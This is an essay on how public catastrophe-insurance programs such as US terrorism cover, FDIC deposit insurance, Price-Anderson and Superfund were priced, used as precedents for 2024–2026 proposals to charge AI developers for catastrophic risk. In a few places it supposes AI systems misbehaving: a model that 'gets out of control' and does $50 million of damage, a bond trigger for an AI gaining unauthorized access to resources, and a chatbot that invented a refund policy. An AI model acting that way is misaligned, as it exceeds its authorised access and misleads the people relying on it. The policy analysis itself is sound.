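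The value of the free guarantee depends on the odds of an attack, which nobody knows. If an attack that cost the government $50 billion had a 1 in 100 chance each year, the guarantee would be worth $500 million a year before any later recovery. At 1 in 1,000, it would be worth $50 million. If the tax recovered 80 percent, the cost to taxpayers would average $100 million or $10 million a year. The program has had no claims since 2002, so there is no record to correct a bad guess about the odds.

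Free cover can also weaken the incentive to avoid risk (moral hazard). CBO is less critical of this effect in terrorism insurance than in flood insurance. Cheap terrorism insurance keeps businesses in places that are likely targets, which CBO counts partly as a benefit because companies in dense business districts gain from being close to one another. The effect is hard to measure because firms have many reasons to stay in Manhattan. Because of deductibles and copayments, insurers keep a large stake in each building they cover, and they can charge customers more in riskier places, but the federal government charges no such price for its share of the risk.

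The program is temporary, and in 2019 Congress extended it through 2027. The case for renewal rests on 2001, when insurers withdrew even where no regulator was holding prices down. CBO adds that coverage reduces demand for disaster aid, an argument also made for flood insurance. Critics can reply that neither point requires the guarantee to be free, and Collier and colleagues prefer a reinsurer that charges for risk. Lawmakers have gradually raised insurers' deductibles and copayments but have never added a premium, probably partly because a premium would be a new annual bill for something businesses have had free for more than two decades, while a higher deductible costs insurers most after an attack.

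### Visible prices, hidden prices and no price

| Program | Who pays in advance | How the price is set | Who pays a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Homeowners and businesses | Regulator, within caps set by the legislature | Its customers, then most Florida policyholders |
| Hurricane Catastrophe Fund | Insurers | Formula using six models, plus charges set by law | Most Florida policyholders |
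| Pool Re | Insurers | By postcode, plus a payment to the Treasury | Treasury lends, Pool Re repays |
| US terrorism program | Nobody | No price | Commercial policyholders, then taxpayers |

Citizens shows that flood insurance is not the only public catastrophe insurance to be underpriced. Its customers saw the price, the legislature controlled it, and for most years from 2007 to 2024 it was well below what the actuaries calculated. The Fund insured against the same storms under the same legislature, but its price included the modeled losses throughout. This fits Collier and colleagues' case for public reinsurance over policies sold to households, though they also want politicians kept out of pricing.

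The American terrorism program does not fit that view well. Its customers are insurers, and the businesses they insure are far less numerous than homeowners, yet its price is the lowest of all. Evidently, a government may charge nothing even when the bill would not go to voters. Britain's experience suggests that a government can charge businesses if it does so from the start, but Britain could also base its price on a series of bombings, while the United States had one enormous attack.

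Four programs are too few to separate these explanations. The two Florida programs differ in who sees the price, but also in how much they can lose and whether customers have to join. The two terrorism programs differ in country, number of past attacks and starting year. Collier and colleagues drew their lesson from three of these programs and flood insurance, so their agreement with the pattern adds little independent support. None of the four has a visible price that lawmakers left alone or a hidden price that insurers fought hard to lower. A program of either kind would be a better test than another case like Citizens.

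## 1957 to 2026: levies on banks, nuclear operators and chemical firms

An AI risk levy would fall on a few large companies, so the closest precedents are charges on banks, nuclear operators, and oil and chemical firms. Voters never get a bill for these charges, which makes a revolt like the one against the 2012 flood reform unlikely. But each company has far more at stake than a homeowner does and can hire lobbyists, and some can threaten to move abroad.

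### Why most banks paid nothing for ten years

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has insured bank deposits since 1934. Banks pay premiums into a fund that the FDIC uses to repay insured depositors when a bank fails. The FDIC judges the fund's strength by the reserve ratio, the fund's net worth divided by insured deposits.

For more than fifty years every bank paid the same rate, about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits. By 1950 the deposit insurance fund had passed $1 billion, and banks complained that the rate was too high and the fund too big. Congress gave them rebates. Konstas's *A Moving-Average Formula for Calculating Deposit Insurance Assessments* reports that the rebates cut the rate banks actually paid to less than half the official one in all but one year from 1950 to 1980. Many banks then failed in the 1980s, and by 1991 the fund had a deficit of $7 billion.

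In 1989 Congress set the deposit insurance fund's minimum reserves at 1.25 percent of insured deposits, and in 1991 it told the FDIC to keep the fund at that level and charge riskier banks more. A fund with $12.5 billion against $1 trillion of insured deposits would be exactly at the minimum. If it earned $500 million in interest and spent $100 million on running costs over the next year while insured deposits grew by 6 percent, it would have $12.9 billion and need $13.25 billion. Banks would have to pay the other $350 million, about 3 cents per $100 of insured deposits. If bank failures also cost the fund $8 billion that year, banks would have to pay 79 cents per $100. The law let the FDIC spread such a charge over up to 15 years, provided it charged at least 23 cents per $100 in the meantime.

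The rule charges banks the most when they can least afford it. Konstas applied it to 1940 through 1995, without the 15-year option, and found that banks would have paid 63 cents per $100 in 1991, about 85 percent of that year's profits, and nothing in 1992.

In 1996 Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks anything while the ratio was at or above 1.25 percent. About 95 percent of banks fitted that description, according to Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*, and until the end of 2006 they paid no premium. More than 1,100 new banks, with $262 billion in deposits, had never paid one at all. The FDIC also did not charge the riskiest banks in proportion to their risk:

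| Bank's condition | Failed within five years (1985–2000 data) | Rate in 1993 | Rate from late 1996 to 2006 | Rate in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized, top two ratings | 0.77% | 23 cents | 0 | 5 to 7 cents |
| Adequately capitalized, middle rating | 5.51% | 29 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Undercapitalized, bottom two ratings | 28.84% | 31 cents | 27 cents | 43 cents |

In 1993 the worst banks paid about a third more than the best ones, although banks like them had failed 37 times as often. Even in 2007, when the worst banks paid 43 cents per $100 of deposits, the rate was well below what failures of such banks had cost in the past. Lobbying does not seem to explain this discount. Garnett and colleagues write that a premium matching the risk might itself push a weak bank into failure, and the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, gave the same reason in March 2009.

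The decade of free insurance is harder to defend. From 2001 the FDIC asked Congress for permission to charge every bank, arguing that free insurance encouraged recklessness and made old banks subsidize new ones. The Cato Institute objected to another part of the plan, which would have relaxed the requirement to refill the fund quickly. It thought the fund might then stay in deficit until taxpayers had to cover the shortfall.

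Congress agreed in February 2006 to let the FDIC charge all banks, but it gave established banks $4.7 billion of credits toward their future premiums. It also required the FDIC to pay back half of any money in the fund between 1.35 and 1.5 percent of insured deposits, and everything above 1.5 percent. The fund's reserve ratio had fallen from 1.33 percent at the end of 1996 to 1.21 percent at the end of 2006. It rose only to 1.22 percent over the next year, largely because of the credits.

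### What the 2008 crisis cost the fund

Between March 2008 and the end of 2009, the fund fell from $52.8 billion to minus $20.9 billion, even though the FDIC had raised its rates. The negative balance reflected $44 billion set aside for failures the FDIC still expected. The FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of its history of the crisis, reports 489 bank failures from 2008 to 2013.

The FDIC later calculated that, with moderate, steady premiums, the fund would have stayed positive through both banking crises since 1950 only if the reserve ratio had been above 2 percent before each one. In March 2008 the ratio was 1.19 percent, which implies about $4.4 trillion of insured deposits. A 2 percent fund would have held about $89 billion, or $36 billion more than the actual fund. Reaching that level was practically impossible because the law required the FDIC to return everything above 1.5 percent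 to the banks.

The banks then paid much of the shortfall during a recession. The FDIC raised every bank's rate by 7 cents per $100 at the start of 2009 and collected a special charge of $5.5 billion that September. It had planned a much larger special charge but reduced it, partly because Congress had just given it a bigger credit line at the Treasury. In December it made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, $45.7 billion in all. The fund was positive again by mid-2011, and the FDIC never drew on the Treasury during the crisis. If it had, banks would have been legally required to repay the loan. Congress forgave part of the flood program's debt, but it has left banks responsible for the deposit fund's losses. The low premiums therefore mainly hurt the banks that survived, because they paid for the ones that failed.

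The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the crisis, raised the minimum ratio to 1.35 percent, removed the ceiling on the fund and ended the compulsory payouts. The FDIC set itself a long-run target of 2 percent. Dodd-Frank also shifted more of the cost to big banks. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which held about 20 percent of the industry's assets, had paid about 30 percent of its premiums. Afterward they paid about 20 percent.

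Pressure to cut premiums returned in the good years. The ratio fell below the new minimum in 2020 but had climbed to 1.48 percent by mid-2026, according to Compliance Alliance. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to lower its basic rates by 2 cents per $100 for small banks and 1 cent for large ones. The safest small banks would pay 3 cents instead of 5. The proposal would also treat banks with up to $30 billion in assets as small, which would reclassify 76 banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, says the agency is keeping its 2 percent target but concedes that the cuts will slow progress toward it, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*. ICBA, the community banks' trade group, says it has long argued for lower premiums for its members once the ratio reaches the legal minimum.

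Premiums have fallen, or regulators have proposed cutting them, in each long quiet period (1950, 1996 and now 2026). Konstas points out that there is no widely accepted method for deciding how big the fund should be, so the cuts may not all be mistakes. But the 2026 cuts would come while the fund is well short of the size the FDIC's own study recommended.

### Nuclear operators pay after the accident

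In 1957 Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, and the companies wanted a limit on what they would owe if one released radiation. The Price-Anderson Act gave them the limit and, in return, made sure that victims would get some money. The arrangement for large reactors now has three layers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums:

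1. Each site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If damage to the public exceeds that, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million each. With 95 reactors this comes to $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the two layers together to about $16.3 billion.
3. Above that the operators owe nothing more. Congress would decide whether to pay victims, and the law does not say where the money would come from.

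Reactor owners fund the second layer through a retrospective premium, which they pay only after a disaster. Suppose an accident in Ohio does $5 billion of damage. The site's insurer pays $500 million, and the owners of the country's 95 reactors owe the rest, about $47 million per reactor, including uninvolved owners in Arizona. They don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the victims would wait about two years for the full amount. Nobody has ever had to pay this premium. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million of payments in today's dollars, far below the first layer's limit.

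Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, so operators and their insurers would cover at most 53 percent of the damage. The subsidy may be smaller than that suggests, because without a cap, a utility facing a $90 billion bill would go bankrupt with most of it unpaid. Price-Anderson makes other operators contribute, so victims could probably collect more than they could from one bankrupt company.

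The sharing rule does little to reward careful operators, because they owe as much as careless ones. The federal government also charged operators a fee for its own promise to cover them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), which proposes a similar program for AI developers, notes that the government set this fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running it more safely.

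Congress sets the terms and has been generous to new designs. Several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each at one plant count as a single reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The owner of six 120-megawatt units would therefore owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, compared with $995.6 million for six full-size reactors. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premium.

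Even so, the main charge has stayed in place. Congress has renewed the law five times, most recently in 2024, when it extended it for 40 years. The maximum retrospective premium rises with inflation every five years without a new vote, so an operator that wanted it frozen would have to persuade Congress to act. The industry also wants the law to continue, because it considers the liability cap essential to building any new reactor.

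### The Superfund taxes lapse

Congress set up Superfund in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste sites such as Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where buried chemicals had driven families from their homes. The companies that polluted a site are supposed to pay for its cleanup. If they have vanished or have no money, a trust fund pays instead, which makes it a public answer to the judgment-proof problem. Congress financed the fund mostly through taxes on crude oil and 42 basic chemicals, and in 1986 it added a small tax on the income of large corporations.

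Congress set the tax rates in law. In the early 1990s they were 9.7 cents per barrel of oil and between 22 cents and $4.87 per ton of chemicals. A company that had disposed of its waste carefully paid as much per ton as one that had dumped it in a river, and oil and chemical firms objected to this. They said the taxes punished whole industries for what particular companies had done, often decades earlier. They also wanted Congress to rewrite the liability rules, under which one company could have to pay to clean up a whole site.

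The taxes expired on December 31, 1995. Republicans had taken control of Congress that year, and many of them would not renew the taxes without changes to the liability rules that Democrats opposed. President Clinton kept asking Congress to renew them, but President George W. Bush did not. Cleanups continued at first because the fund had a large balance. The balance ran out in about 2003, and Congress then paid for the program mostly out of general tax revenue.

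The taxes lapsed without any member of Congress having to vote to abolish them, and the cost reached taxpayers only several years later. Arnold's idea of traceable costs would predict this pattern, although here the beneficiaries were companies rather than voters.

Congress restored the taxes when it was looking for money. The infrastructure law of 2021 brought back the chemical taxes from July 2022, after a gap of more than 26 years, at twice their old rates. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 brought back the oil tax from January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel. Consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1995, so in real terms the chemical rates were roughly unchanged and the oil tax was somewhat lower.

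Foreign competition is very unlikely to have been the decisive argument against the Superfund taxes. Foreign companies selling in the United States had to pay much the same as American ones, because the taxes applied to imported oil and to many imported products made from the taxed chemicals, and exporters could get the chemical tax back. The expiry date did more damage to the taxes. Trout suggests an expiry date for an AI program too, so that it does not outlive its usefulness, but as with Superfund, an expiry date can help the companies that pay.

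### The bank levies that Congress dropped

After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers in Washington tried to make large financial companies pay in advance for the next one. In December 2009 the House passed a bill that would have collected up to $150 billion from them to wind down any giant firm that failed. The Senate's version had a $50 billion fund. Republicans called it a bailout fund and said it would encourage banks to take risks. In May 2010 the Senate voted 93 to 5 for a compromise that removed it.

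Dodd-Frank instead lets the FDIC borrow from the Treasury to wind down a large failed financial company. If selling the company's assets does not cover the loan, the FDIC must charge other large financial companies the rest. This resembles the second layer of Price-Anderson, but with no fixed sum per company. Taxpayers carry the risk until the loan is repaid, and Congress would have to resist pressure to cancel the charge when the surviving banks were probably weak too.

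In June 2010 House and Senate negotiators added a second levy to the bill, a charge of about $19 billion on the biggest banks and hedge funds to cover the bill's cost to the budget. Scott Brown, a Republican senator from Massachusetts whose vote the Democrats needed, objected that banks would pass the cost on to their customers. The negotiators reopened the bill and removed the levy. They made up the money by closing the government's bank rescue program early and raising the minimum ratio for the deposit insurance fund from 1.15 to 1.35 percent.

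Large banks still had to pay more. Dodd-Frank told the FDIC to shield small banks from the cost of the higher minimum, and from mid-2016 the FDIC collected a surcharge from banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The surcharge was set at 4.5 cents per $100 a year until the fund reached the new 1.35 percent minimum or until the end of 2018. Congress had refused a new, conspicuous levy on big banks but accepted a higher charge on the same banks through an existing system. In both debates, lawmakers argued mostly about bailouts and who would really bear the cost, and foreign competition was not a main issue.

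### Britain's bank levy and the threat to leave

Britain is a better test of the competitiveness argument, because its largest bank openly considered leaving. The government introduced a bank levy in 2011, charged on a bank's liabilities after some deductions. The chancellor, George Osborne, raised the rate repeatedly, to 0.21 percent by April 2015. Banks headquartered in Britain paid on their worldwide business, while foreign banks paid only on their British business. This rule hit HSBC and Standard Chartered especially hard, because both did most of their business outside Britain, in Asia and elsewhere. HSBC's levy for 2014 was about $1.1 billion.

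In April 2015 HSBC announced that it was reviewing whether to move its headquarters. In his July budget Osborne said he would cut the levy in steps to 0.10 percent by 2021 and from then on charge it only on British business. The following February HSBC decided to keep its headquarters in London.

The timing suggests that the threat worked, but HSBC had other complaints, including new rules that forced it to separate its British retail bank from its investment bank. It might have stayed anyway, since moving such a large headquarters is expensive and London had advantages that Hong Kong lacked. Taxing a bank's foreign business because its head office was in Britain was also poor design, and a chancellor might have corrected it without a threat.

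In the same budget, Osborne added an 8 percent surcharge on bank profits above £25 million, and the Treasury expected the two changes together to raise slightly more from banks over the next five years. The burden shifted from banks that could plausibly leave to domestic lenders that could not, and smaller banks protested. In 2021 the government announced that it would cut the surcharge to 3 percent from 2023, when the general tax on company profits was due to rise. Ministers said the cut would help keep British banking competitive.

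So the threat to leave seems to have mostly influenced which activities Britain taxed. A levy on a company's worldwide business gives it a reason to move its headquarters, while a levy on its sales in a country applies wherever it is based. This difference would matter for an AI levy too, although a country that charges only for local sales might miss the risk from a dangerous model that a developer trains there and sells elsewhere.

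### When companies accept a charge

Companies sometimes support charges on themselves. In 2009 the American Bankers Association and the community banks' group both supported the FDIC's requirement that banks prepay $45.7 billion in premiums. The banks would have owed that money anyway, and the alternative was another special charge or a Treasury loan on which they would eventually pay the interest. They could also record the prepayment as an asset and count the cost quarter by quarter, so their profits did not drop at once. At a meeting the FDIC held in 2010, bankers all said they preferred steady, predictable premiums to high ones in a crisis. That preference is sincere, but they also want low premiums whenever the fund looks healthy, and a steady premium has to be higher than they want in good years.

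Payers can also disagree with one another. ICBA supports lower rates for its members because it says small banks should not pay for the risk posed by giant ones, and it welcomed the FDIC's decision to exempt most of them from a special charge in 2023. A regulator who wants to charge the largest firms can therefore find allies inside the industry. But small banks are spread across the country, so most members of Congress have some in their districts, while smaller firms in some other industries are less widespread.

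Nuclear operators have gone furthest in monitoring one another's safety. Each stands to pay for another company's accident, so each has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) explains that operators own a mutual insurer whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety advice. When one company's managers ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's top two executives lost their jobs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, suggests that AI developers might need a mutual insurer of their own.

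The operators probably police one another mainly for reasons other than the shared premium. After Three Mile Island they also feared stricter regulation and a loss of public trust that would have hurt all of them, and Trout gives weight to both. Price-Anderson also limits what they can owe, a protection that Superfund never offered chemical firms and a bank levy never offered banks. Nuclear power stations cannot move abroad, so the operators' willingness to pay is weak evidence that companies able to move would pay too.

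## 2024 to 2026: proposals to charge AI developers for catastrophic risk

Suppose an AI developer could raise at most $100 billion by selling everything it owned, and its work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected annual loss is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss from lawsuits is only about $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster for $300 million a year would cut the total expected loss by $500 million a year, but it would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

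This is the judgment-proof problem, and most of the proposals since 2024 try to make developers bear some of the cost that lawsuits don't recover. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, illustrates the possible scale with Hurricane Katrina (about $125 billion of damage) and the coronavirus pandemic (an estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States). Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that moves money and computing power into safety may fall behind rivals that don't.

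Whether a developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could pay $20 billion, which is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company but less than a sixth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to persuade investors to invest more. These judgments use mid-2025 finances, and the leading start-ups have grown quickly since.

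### Insurers are taking AI out of their policies

A developer could in principle insure itself against a disaster it could not pay for, but hardly anyone sells that cover. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, which would cover at most 0.03 percent of a trillion-dollar disaster, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington research organization CSIS. Trout points out that existing business policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and an AI catastrophe could easily involve one of these.

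Insurers have also begun to exclude ordinary AI losses. Most business policies written before the AI boom don't mention AI, and insurers and customers have generally assumed that they cover it. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Wording proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG says it has no current plans to.

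CSIS attributes the retreat partly to correlated losses. One faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once, much as one flood hits every house along a river. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI. Past losses are a poor guide, ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

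### A fee for every training run

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government insure developers against the disasters that private insurers will not cover, and charge them for it. Joining would be compulsory for anyone training a model above a threshold of "effective compute". This is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. The factor keeps the threshold meaningful as developers learn to do more with fewer calculations. The scheme would work like this:

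1. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, chooses disaster scenarios and estimates how bad each would be.
2. Every year or so, the government surveys experts, including the developers themselves. A typical question would be how likely a given disaster is, within a given time, from a model trained with a given amount of compute.
3. The government combines the answers with its damage estimates to produce a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
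4. A developer pays the fee for each training run. It may train a model above the threshold only if it took part in the last survey, and it might get a small discount for having answered several in a row.

If the survey's estimate is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer's model causes the trillion-dollar disaster, and the developer trains one such model a year, the fee is $1 billion. That is ten times what the threat of lawsuits costs the developer.

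A fee that depends only on compute will reward careful developers no better than the old federal fee rewarded careful nuclear operators. Suppose five similar developers each pay $1 billion, and one of them buys the $300 million safeguard. The industry's average risk falls by a tenth, so if the experts notice, every developer's fee falls by $100 million. The careful developer has spent $300 million to save $100 million, while its four competitors have saved $400 million in total. Separate fees for each company would fix this, but the experts would then have to know which safeguards each company really uses.

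The scheme also depends on changing the law to make developers strictly and exclusively liable for these disasters, so that victims would not have to prove negligence and could sue only the developer. Trout thinks the survey would work much less well if responsibility were spread among many companies.

### Paying people to answer honestly

Developers know the most about their own models and have the strongest reason to play down the danger. Trout would deal with this through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In Prelec's version, an answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share (averaged over respondents), and a second score rewards accurate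 predictions. An invented survey might come out like this:

| Chance of the disaster in a year | Predicted share | Actual share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 20% | −0.69 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 50% | +0.11 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 30% | +0.69 |

Respondents expect to earn the most by answering honestly, because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An engineer who puts the chance above 1 in 1,000 has probably seen something worrying, and will suspect that others have seen it too. She therefore expects that answer to be more common than the group predicts, and so to earn her the most. Nobody needs to know the true risk to work out the payments, so the rule can be used for a disaster that has never happened, but it requires respondents to believe that most others are answering honestly.

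A developer also has to weigh the payment against its fee. If the fee follows the average of 200 answers, a developer that believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 can cut its $1 billion fee by $5 million by answering zero. To deter this, lying would have to cost the developer more than $5 million, which is a lot of money to stake on one survey answer. Trout suggests either raising the payments dramatically or ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

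Ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee would be cheaper. It would also discourage developers from agreeing to understate the risk, because each could raise its competitors' fees by breaking the agreement. But developers could exaggerate the risk for the same reason. Trout also proposes having independent experts far outnumber developers, fining collusion heavily, rewarding whistleblowers, and banning private polls of experts just before the survey. He says the rule needs more testing, and even honest answers could be far from the true risk.

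### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their competitors benefit from it too. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money using a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each give a project $1 million, its budget is $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If only one developer contributes, the government adds nothing. The formula favors research that many developers find useful, but it needs safeguards against companies that fund each other's projects to collect the subsidy.

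Money spent on research is not available for victims. If the trillion-dollar disaster happened, the government would probably have to borrow to pay for it, as the flood program did after Katrina. Trout also notes that no government could pay for a disaster that threatened human existence. He says the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes a company take account of the harm it may do to others. Such a tax can change a developer's behavior even if nobody receives a payout.

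### Charges that arrive after the harm

The law professor Gabriel Weil would use the courts instead. He proposes that they award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that point to a risk of much larger ones. Suppose a developer's model gets out of control and does $50 million of damage before engineers stop it. If the court decides that the incident had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming the trillion-dollar disaster, it could add $10 billion in punitive damages. The developer would pay while it still had money, and regulators would not have to calculate a fee in advance.

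Trout doubts this would work. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries would estimate the chances of a catastrophe inconsistently, and some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident as a warning. A developer might also decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

Friedman would make other developers cover what the one that caused a disaster could not pay. If a disaster did $1 trillion in damage and the developer responsible could pay only $100 billion, its competitors would owe the other $900 billion. A formula would set each competitor's share from indicators of its risk, such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A competitor with a 20 percent share would owe $180 billion. This liability should give developers a reason to monitor one another, as nuclear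 operators do, and to share safety tools.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) warns that a serious AI disaster would probably cause a sharp fall in the value of AI companies, so the competitors might be unable to raise the money they owed. Friedman's plan also depends on courts finding the first developer liable. If courts rarely did so, the other developers would face little risk of having to pay.

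### Insurance that developers would buy in advance

Trout's 2025 article proposes compulsory insurance instead of a government fee. The law would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine losses, and would push them to form a mutual insurer like the one nuclear operators own. It would also bar them from meeting the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has little independence from it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that if developers did not form a mutual, the government could more or less force insurers to provide the cover through a joint company, probably at higher prices.

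Dattani, Trout and a colleague say in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that a mutual insurer would also enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has likewise called for compulsory liability insurance modeled on that required for nuclear power.

The amount of cover the law requires matters as much as how accurately the mutual prices it. If the law required $20 billion of cover for a trillion-dollar disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the fair premium would be about $20 million a year before expenses and the catastrophe loading. That is about 2 percent of the expected loss of $1 billion a year. Five developers with $100 billion each could cover at most half of the disaster's cost, and only by ruining themselves. Trout relies more on monitoring than on the price, since an insurer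 that stands to lose $20 billion has good reason to inspect its customers and insist on safeguards.

Catastrophe bonds would let investors take on some of the risk. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the proceeds in safe assets. Investors would receive a yearly payment from the developer but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happened. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to resources, or industry-wide losses reaching a set total. AI Frontiers suggests that each developer's payment should rise or fall with an independent rating of its safety.

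The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand a payment of 10 to 14 percent, because nobody knows the true odds. That is five to seven times the expected loss, whereas many flood policyholders have paid less than their expected losses. Five developers paying about $10 million each would support only $350 million to $500 million of cover, although the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. Trout and colleagues also doubt that the bond market could price the risk by itself, because developers know far more than investors do and someone would still have to assess the risk.

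### Layers with the government on top

Other proposals combine these methods and put a federal backstop above them. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private liability insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for tail risk. Trout and 36 co-authors, some of them staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sketch a similar arrangement with a mutual and catastrophe bonds in the middle. They think private markets could just about handle a disaster costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. In return for covering anything larger, the government could demand better security, more openness and possibly premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

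CSIS also favors layers of coverage like those for nuclear power, with developers collectively paying their share after a disaster, and wants Congress to prepare the backstop in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, because without loss data it would be guessing at the backstop's design. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance to avoid disputes like the one between Merck and its insurers. They fought for years over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and settled in January 2024.

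The CSIS recommendation includes no fee for the federal layer, so taxpayers would carry the risk without compensation, as they do for terrorism. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers manage well, because it would never be used, but this counts only cash payments and not the risk taxpayers would bear. Developers would still have a reason to be careful, because they would lose their own money first. But they would pay nothing for federal coverage of losses above the industry's share, and those losses could be more than 90 percent of the trillion-dollar disaster.

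### Taxes on tokens, revenue and shares

Proposals to tax AI have reached Congress, but they are meant to make up for lost jobs and tax revenue, not to charge for catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported in May that nobody had yet formally introduced such a bill and that most ideas were vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, had both proposed taxing tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin objected that nobody can say exactly what counts as one token.

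That summer, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock that would go into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Three House Democrats then proposed an annual charge, described in Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). A company would pay either 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever was more. For a company with $20 billion of AI revenue, the second option would come to $600 million. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent, but they would not depend on how safely a company developed AI.

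A flat tax that paid into a disaster fund would do little to improve safety. Trout cites the federal oil spill fund, which depends mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. The fund pays victims but gives a company no reason to prevent spills, so he thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation. But a flat tax would be much easier to collect than a risk-based fee, and Congress could raise it later or tie it to risk.

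| Proposal | Who sets the price | When developers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per training run | Surveyed experts and developers, plus an agency's damage estimates | Before a large training run |
| Punitive damages | Judges and juries | After a smaller accident |
| Compulsory cover through a mutual | An insurer owned by the developers | Every year |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, adjusted by a safety rating | Every year |
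| Shared residual liability | A formula in the law | After another developer's disaster |
| Layered backstop | Private insurers for the bottom layer, lawmakers for the top | Partly every year, partly after a disaster |
| Token or revenue tax | Legislature | As they sell AI services |

### Would insurers make AI safer?

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. They base this on cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes hired lawyers after a breach who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might be evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from claims, but the company learned less about what had gone wrong.

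Trout accepts that this happens and that insurance will not work well as regulation without government help. But he argues that strict liability would remove much of the reason to hide evidence of negligence, and that a mutual would behave better than an ordinary insurer. He also argues that crude premiums based on a company's size would still discourage developers from expanding recklessly. Such premiums, like a fee based only on compute, would not reward precautions. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in a mandate, although he did the research before he joined.

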